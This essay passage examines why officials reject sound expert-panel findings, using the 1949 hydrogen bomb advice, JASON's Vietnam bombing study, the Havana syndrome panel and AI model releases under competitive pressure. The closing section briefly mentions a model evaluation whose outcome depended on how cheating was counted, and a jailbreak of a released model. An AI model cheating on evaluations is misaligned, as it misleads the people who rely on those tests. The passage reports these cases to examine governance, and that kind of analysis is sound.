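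The sum also leaves out false alarms. A decision-maker who acts on every finding scores a perfect 1 on the last step, but will sometimes cancel a sound project because the panel was wrong, as Team B was about Soviet weapons. The sum counts a small repair and a cancelled programme equally. It also omits faults that engineers fix before the panel arrives because they know it's coming, since those faults never become findings. Prompting such fixes could be one of the main benefits of regular reviews.

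## Why sound findings are set aside

When a panel's advice changes nothing, its members tend to blame politics, and officials tend to say the panel missed something. Either may be right. The common explanations imply different evidence in the record, so old files can help researchers choose between them.

| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision rested on politics or values | The decision-maker accepts the panel's facts and still decides the other way | The decision-maker disputes the facts |
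| The sponsor was already committed | Orders, spending or public promises older than the report | The sponsor was undecided, or started out agreeing with the panel |
| Rival experts gave another answer | A competing analysis that the decision-maker relied on | The rivals accepted the panel's facts |
| The advice came late | A decision older than the finding | Weeks or months in which someone could have used the finding |
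| Secrecy left the panel without outside supporters | Likely allies who couldn't read the report, and support that grows after its release | Allies who had read it and still lost |
| The panel was unpersuasive or wrong | Readers who point to a particular flaw, or later evidence against the finding | Later evidence that supports the finding |

Several of these can be true at once.

### The hydrogen bomb

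The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met on October 29 and 30, and none of them supported such an effort.

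The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed developing the Super, or hydrogen bomb, partly for technical reasons. It reported that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that nobody could yet say whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. The members still gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The same report urged the commission to develop atomic bombs for the battlefield, so the members weren't against nuclear weapons in general.

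The members disagreed about how firmly to reject the Super. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil in any light, but wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Both groups thought the existing stockpile of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate with if the Soviet Union built a Super.

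All eight committee members advised against a crash programme, and historians often describe only that part of the advice. Oppenheimer conceded in 1954, in testimony quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that the majority had opposed the programme itself. He added that the committee, in advising the commission, had said its own opposition couldn't be permanent.

The five commissioners also split, and their memo to President Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, 1949), is unusually good evidence of why. It first lists the technical points they all accepted: the bomb would probably work, it would take at least three years to develop, and the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time. They also agreed that it might add little to the area that American bombs could destroy by 1956.

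From these shared premises, David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against building the hydrogen bomb at that time. Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to the country's strength and would undermine its efforts for peace. Smyth argued that a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a decision to start at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb with the Pentagon's agreement. Dean feared that a public refusal would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and frighten Western Europe.

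On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In his short statement, he cited his duty to defend the country and didn't answer the committee's arguments.

Truman had the commission's memo by November 14, eleven weeks before he decided, so the advice wasn't late. Most of the commissioners opposed the hydrogen bomb, so the panel's sponsor wasn't committed to it. There were rival experts, and the commissioners wrote that several scientists had become "missionaries" for the project. But commissioners on both sides could still agree on the technical facts, so the rivals seem to have given Truman a different recommendation more than a different analysis.

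Secrecy may have hurt the hydrogen bomb's opponents a little. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement about the bomb, but the government kept most of the report secret until 1974. Garwin could later use public information to criticize the supersonic airliner, while physicists outside the government knew much less about the hydrogen bomb. Publicity might not have helped, though, because Americans had just learned that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, and many would presumably have wanted the United States to build a more powerful weapon.

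The remaining explanation, politics and values, fits the record best. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb depended on how the Soviet Union would respond to American restraint and how much risk he would accept to avoid owning such a weapon, and physicists had no special knowledge of either.

### What the 1951 breakthrough changes

In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which used radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel. The design the committee had considered would probably have failed. The United States tested the new principle on November 1, 1952, in an explosion about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

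The committee had said that the weapon would probably work within five years, and it did. Its forecast for the Soviet Union was less accurate. The majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but they tested a true one six years later, in November 1955.

Oppenheimer's response to the breakthrough also suggests that the committee's advice was less purely moral than it sounds. He stopped opposing the programme after he saw the new design, although it would kill just as many civilians as the old one. His doubts about whether the Super would work had probably mattered more to him than the majority's statement implies. By mixing technical doubts with moral ones, the committee made it easy for opponents to treat all of its advice as the moral opinion of some physicists.

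Whether Truman should have taken the advice depends partly on how far behind the Soviet Union the United States would have fallen by waiting. The American hydrogen bomb programme took 33 months from his announcement to the test. Suppose he had refused, and a successor had started the programme only in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. At the same speed, the United States would have tested a full hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union did. With its large stockpile of atomic bombs, the country could probably have tolerated that gap.

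*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article written soon after the government released the report, judged that the committee had been basically correct. The calculation supports that view, but it assumes that American scientists would have found the crucial idea just as quickly if they had started later and that Soviet scientists would have worked no faster. Truman's decision is easier to defend than its result, because his fear was reasonable and he couldn't have done the calculation without knowing how long the gap would be.

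### The bombing of North Vietnam

In 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted a panel's finding but couldn't get the decision that followed from it. American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam since early 1965, partly to stop it from sending men and supplies to the war in the South. The panel, JASON, studied the results that summer and found that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to keep fighting there.

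The argument was that North Vietnam was a farming country with few factories worth destroying, and that its allies supplied its weapons. Its forces in the South needed few supplies, which porters and trucks could carry by another route if bombs closed one. More bombing would run into the same problem.

JASON also proposed an alternative, a barrier of sensors and mines across the infiltration routes, with aircraft to attack whatever the sensors detected. According to the Nautilus Institute, the bombing and barrier studies strongly influenced McNamara's view that the United States couldn't win the war. He quickly set up an organisation to build the barrier, and in October he advised President Johnson to stop increasing the bombing.

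The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, disagreed with JASON's report and wanted heavier attacks. Johnson continued the bombing and approved new targets in 1967. He restricted it in March 1968 and ended it that autumn, more than two years after the report.

By the usual test for influence, JASON's study is much more likely to have shaped the barrier than any change in the bombing. The barrier's details came from the study, and McNamara acted within weeks. By 1968, the failure to win, the casualties, the protests and the hope of peace talks were all pushing Johnson to stop the bombing, regardless of JASON's work.

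Johnson rejected the advice partly because the Joint Chiefs were telling him the opposite and had more standing with Congress than a group of professors. His commitment to the bombing was a bigger reason. He had been bombing for well over a year, and stopping would have meant admitting that the campaign had failed, giving up something he hoped to trade in negotiations, and taking the blame if the South then lost. Following the advice when it came would have spared two years of bombing.

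The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. JASON wasn't widely known until the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, leaked in 1971, so members of Congress who wanted to end the bombing in 1966 couldn't cite its study. But the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had read the study and agreed with it, and he couldn't persuade the president, so a few more senators might have failed too.

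JASON seems to have been right about the bombing, since the North kept supplying its forces throughout. The barrier it proposed was less successful, because the military never finished the ground section and many supplies still got through Laos, although the sensors helped aircraft find trucks there. McNamara could adopt the barrier, the less reliable half of JASON's advice, without anyone having to stop what they were doing. When a panel offers its sponsor a new project alongside bad news, the sponsor may act only on the project.

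### The Havana syndrome panel

In late 2016 American diplomats in Havana began to report vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms, and officials in other countries later reported similar experiences. The US government calls these "anomalous health incidents". Many of those affected believe Russia attacked them with some kind of energy weapon.

In 2021 the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, and the CIA's deputy director set up a panel of scientists, doctors and engineers to look for possible causes. The IC Experts Panel ("IC" stands for intelligence community, the American spy agencies as a group) received dozens of briefings and more than 1,000 classified documents, and some of those affected shared their medical records.

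The panel concentrated on the incidents that were hardest to explain. These had four features:

- a sudden sound or pressure, sometimes in only one ear
- vertigo, loss of balance or ear pain at almost the same time
- a strong sense that the sensation came from a particular place or direction
- no known medical or environmental cause

For each possible cause, the panel then asked whether a hidden device could produce it and whether it would reach a person, enter the body, affect living tissue and produce these symptoms. A cause counted as plausible only if every member saw at least some credible evidence on all five points and nothing else ruled it out.

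The panel looked for "some credible evidence" for each possible cause, which is a fairly low bar. Pulsed electromagnetic energy, particularly radio waves, met it despite gaps in the information. Ultrasound met it only if the source was close to the victim. The panel found that stress and suggestion couldn't explain the four features on their own, but might explain other incidents. It also acknowledged that very little systematic research existed on how the relevant signals affect people. The finding meant that such a weapon was possible, but it didn't establish that anyone had used one.

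Thirteen months after the panel's summary came out, the spy agencies seemed to contradict it. According to the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023), five of seven agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible for the incidents. The other two thought it "unlikely", with low confidence.

### Did the panel and the agencies answer the same question?

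For the most part they didn't. The panel asked what could cause the symptoms, and stated that it hadn't examined whether a foreign actor was involved. The agencies asked whether a foreign actor had done it. In February 2022 Haines and Burns (2022), in *Statement from DNI Haines and DCIA Burns*, had themselves presented these as separate pieces of work. (William Burns was the CIA's director.)

Both answers could be right. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a hostile state had a suitable weapon and, if it did, a 30% chance that it had used the weapon on American officials. The chance of an attack would then be 15%. American intelligence standards define "very unlikely" as roughly 5% to 20%, so an analyst could accept everything the panel said about radio waves and still judge an attack "very unlikely".

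But the agencies assessed what caused the symptoms as well as who was responsible. Most judged that a deliberate mechanism of any kind was very unlikely, and that ordinary illnesses, existing conditions and environmental factors were probably the cause. The panel had also assessed the cause, and had said that such conditions couldn't easily explain a subset of the incidents.

Even this disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the agencies were describing hundreds of reports and the panel was describing only the most puzzling ones. If 950 of 1,000 reports had ordinary causes, the agencies would be right about the reports as a whole, and the panel could still be right about the other 50.

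The agencies should have dealt with the puzzling cases separately, but they didn't in the unclassified 2023 assessment. They mentioned the panel only to explain why two agencies had low confidence, and didn't say why the panel's argument about the four features hadn't persuaded the other five. The classified version may have explained this.

The next assessment, the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), was better. Five agencies still judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign actor was responsible, even for a subset of the cases. One agency now judged that there was a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon on a small number of people. Another gave the same odds that such a weapon existed, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these incidents. Both agencies had low confidence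 in their judgments and had changed their views because of new intelligence about foreign research.

### Which explanation fits the Havana case

Rival experts clearly influenced the agencies, which relied partly on medical research, including a 2021 JASON review of early NIH data that found no consistent set of injuries. Two restricted-access panels had therefore given the agencies conflicting evidence. The NIH studies, published in 2024, also found no consistent evidence of brain injury.

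David Relman, a Stanford scientist who led the government's expert panels, objected in an editorial published with those studies, according to Axios' *Russian assassination unit linked to U.S. officials' "Havana syndrome"* (2024). He pointed out that his earlier work had found cases unlike any disorder in the medical literature. The panel had also seen short-lived signs of nerve-cell injury in a few people. Normal scans do remove what once looked like the strongest evidence of an attack, but they don't show that nothing happened to the patients, because doctors examined some of them long after their symptoms began.

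The evidence that the agencies were already committed is mixed. They had published an earlier assessment in January 2022, shortly before the panel's summary appeared. An official with the syndrome wrote in War on the Rocks that White House staff had privately admitted that the CIA ignored intelligence that challenged its beliefs. Relman told CBS News that officials had dismissed his studies and in some cases "buried" them. But Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* that Burns, the CIA director, began the job expecting to find that Russia was responsible and changed his mind during the investigation. The CIA could still have become defensive later, but it's hard to argue that Burns had made up his mind in advance.

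Secrecy limited scientific scrutiny of the panel's work more than it limited support for the panel. The panel's full report, *Anomalous Health Incidents* (2022), carried Top Secret markings. On March 30, 2023, four weeks after the agencies' assessment, Microwave News' *Pulsed RF* (2023) described the report as newly declassified and heavily redacted. The panel already had supporters among the victims and in Congress, but it lacked outside physicists and doctors who could check its reasoning in detail and tell the agencies whether it was sound.

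### The dispute since 2025

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, withdrew both assessments. Her office accused the analysts of leaving out evidence that didn't fit, suppressing other explanations, and relying on an ethically flawed medical study, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Her office also said they had limited the collection of intelligence to protect their conclusion. NIH's director welcomed the decision and said the 2023 assessment had misrepresented his agency's work, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*.

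If those charges are true, the agencies were much more committed than Burns's change of mind suggests. A subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee complained in 2024 that the agencies obstructed its inquiry. But Gabbard's office isn't a neutral judge, since one of her officials reportedly asked analysts in 2025 to rewrite a different assessment so nobody could use it against her or the president, according to CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*.

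Withdrawing a badly made assessment doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. The 2023 analysts had named evidence that would make them reconsider, such as a device that caused these symptoms and that an adversary was using at the time. In late 2024 the government secretly bought a portable device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts. Martí Noticias' *Nuevo libro sigue el rastro de Rusia en La Habana* says a military laboratory has since tested it on rats and sheep. The purchase makes the panel's claim about concealable sources more believable, but there is no public evidence that anyone used such a device on the diplomats.

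The government now treats the danger more seriously. In July 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had paid nearly $3 million to people affected and had renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team, according to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026). Biddle (2026) reported in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate* that a phone-tracking company had joined a government task force on Havana syndrome.

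Two CBS producers who have covered Havana syndrome for about ten years have written a new book about it. They blame Russia for at least some incidents but admit that they lack conclusive proof. They also think officials played down the injuries because of bureaucratic dysfunction, careerism and political fear rather than an organised plot. In a December 2 interview carried by WXXI News, *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026), they still argued that parts of the government had covered up the evidence. Sceptics strongly disagree, and Skeptic's *Selling Fear and Half-Truths* accuses their programme of ignoring assessments that discredited its claims.

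It is too early to say that officials wrongly set aside a sound finding. The panel's modest claim, that radio waves could explain some cases, has held up fairly well. The larger claim that others built on it, that a foreign state attacked American officials, remains unproven. The agencies probably reached their 2023 assessment because they were answering a different question and found the medical evidence against an attack more convincing. They may also have been defensive, but judging that would require access to the secret files.

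### When officials may reject a panel

Advisers usually know only some of what a decision depends on. The 1949 committee knew a lot about deuterium and much less about what Western Europe would do if the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and the United States didn't. Fermi and Rabi wrote that nobody could separate the question from "broad national policy", which was Truman's responsibility. Smyth, who agreed with the committee's advice, told Truman that he was keenly aware of his "lack of special competence" in such matters.

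Advisers also don't answer for the result. If Truman had refused the hydrogen bomb and Stalin had used one to threaten Berlin, voters could have punished Truman's party but not an adviser like Rabi. A panel whose advice was always binding would make decisions for people who couldn't remove it.

Rabi accepted that the government was free to ignore Oppenheimer's advice, but saw no need to put him on trial. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether to let Oppenheimer keep his security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. Rabi testified that officials who didn't want Oppenheimer's advice could stop asking for it ("you don't consult him period", quoted in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The commission took away his clearance anyway. Punishing an adviser is much worse than ignoring one, because the members of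 the next panel will notice.

These arguments allow officials to reject a panel's advice, but not to do so without explanation. An official who rejects advice because of something the panel couldn't see can say so. The usual reply to officials who claim the final decision is therefore that they should give reasons, as a duty to answer would require. The commissioners' memo shows how useful written reasons can be. Dean wrote down which facts he accepted and what he feared, so anyone can now see that he understood the committee and disagreed with it about the Soviet Union. Nobody can say with much confidence that this was also true of Truman.

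There are two fair objections to requiring officials to explain why they set a finding aside. Their reasons may be secret, and a president who says openly that he doubts an ally's courage will damage relations with that ally. Officials can also invent respectable reasons afterwards. Secrecy is easier to deal with, because the decision-maker can give the reasons in a classified letter to the panel and to the legislators who oversee the programme. Invented reasons are harder to prevent. It helps if officials must also name the evidence that would change their minds, as the analysts did in 2023, because a false reason is likely to be hard to defend once that evidence appears.

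### AI companies under competitive pressure

Suppose a panel tells an AI company that its new model is dangerous, but a competitor is about to release something similar and the company releases the model anyway. All six explanations could apply, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

Of the reasons sound findings are set aside, late advice is the easiest to document, since outside testers were short of time with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Competition gives companies a reason to keep testing periods short, but hurried planning could also shorten them.

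Secrecy could also isolate a panel. Contracts have let companies block or redact reports, so customers, legislators and other scientists may never learn that a panel objected. These contracts are good evidence that a company could suppress a finding, but they do not show that any company has done so.

A company may also sincerely disagree with the panel. For example, METR's estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. When methods are this uncertain, a company's researchers can reasonably reach a different answer, and they usually know more about the model. But they work for the company and may own shares in it, so their disagreement is weaker evidence than a disagreement between two outside groups.

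Showing that a company was already committed is much harder, because launch plans and sales contracts are private. Public reviews of AI models also tend to assess risks without recommending a decision, so there is no clear AI equivalent of the 1949 advice to test. If competition were driving the decisions, companies would accept findings they could address in a few days and resist equally serious ones that would delay a release by months. OpenAI's repairs after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak fit the first half of that pattern, but a company that took safety seriously would have made the same repairs.

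A company could also accept the panel's facts and still release the model, arguing that a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. Dean made much the same argument about the Soviet Union. The argument isn't always wrong, but the committee's reply applies here too. The company should explain how building a dangerous model itself would make its rival's less dangerous.

The accountability argument is weaker for a company than it was for Truman. A chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors, who would profit from a successful release, while many of the people at risk have no vote in the company. The company therefore owes a fuller explanation than a president does when it overrules a panel. It could make that explanation easier to believe by telling evaluators the planned release date before testing starts, so that they can report whether the date changed after they found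 a problem.
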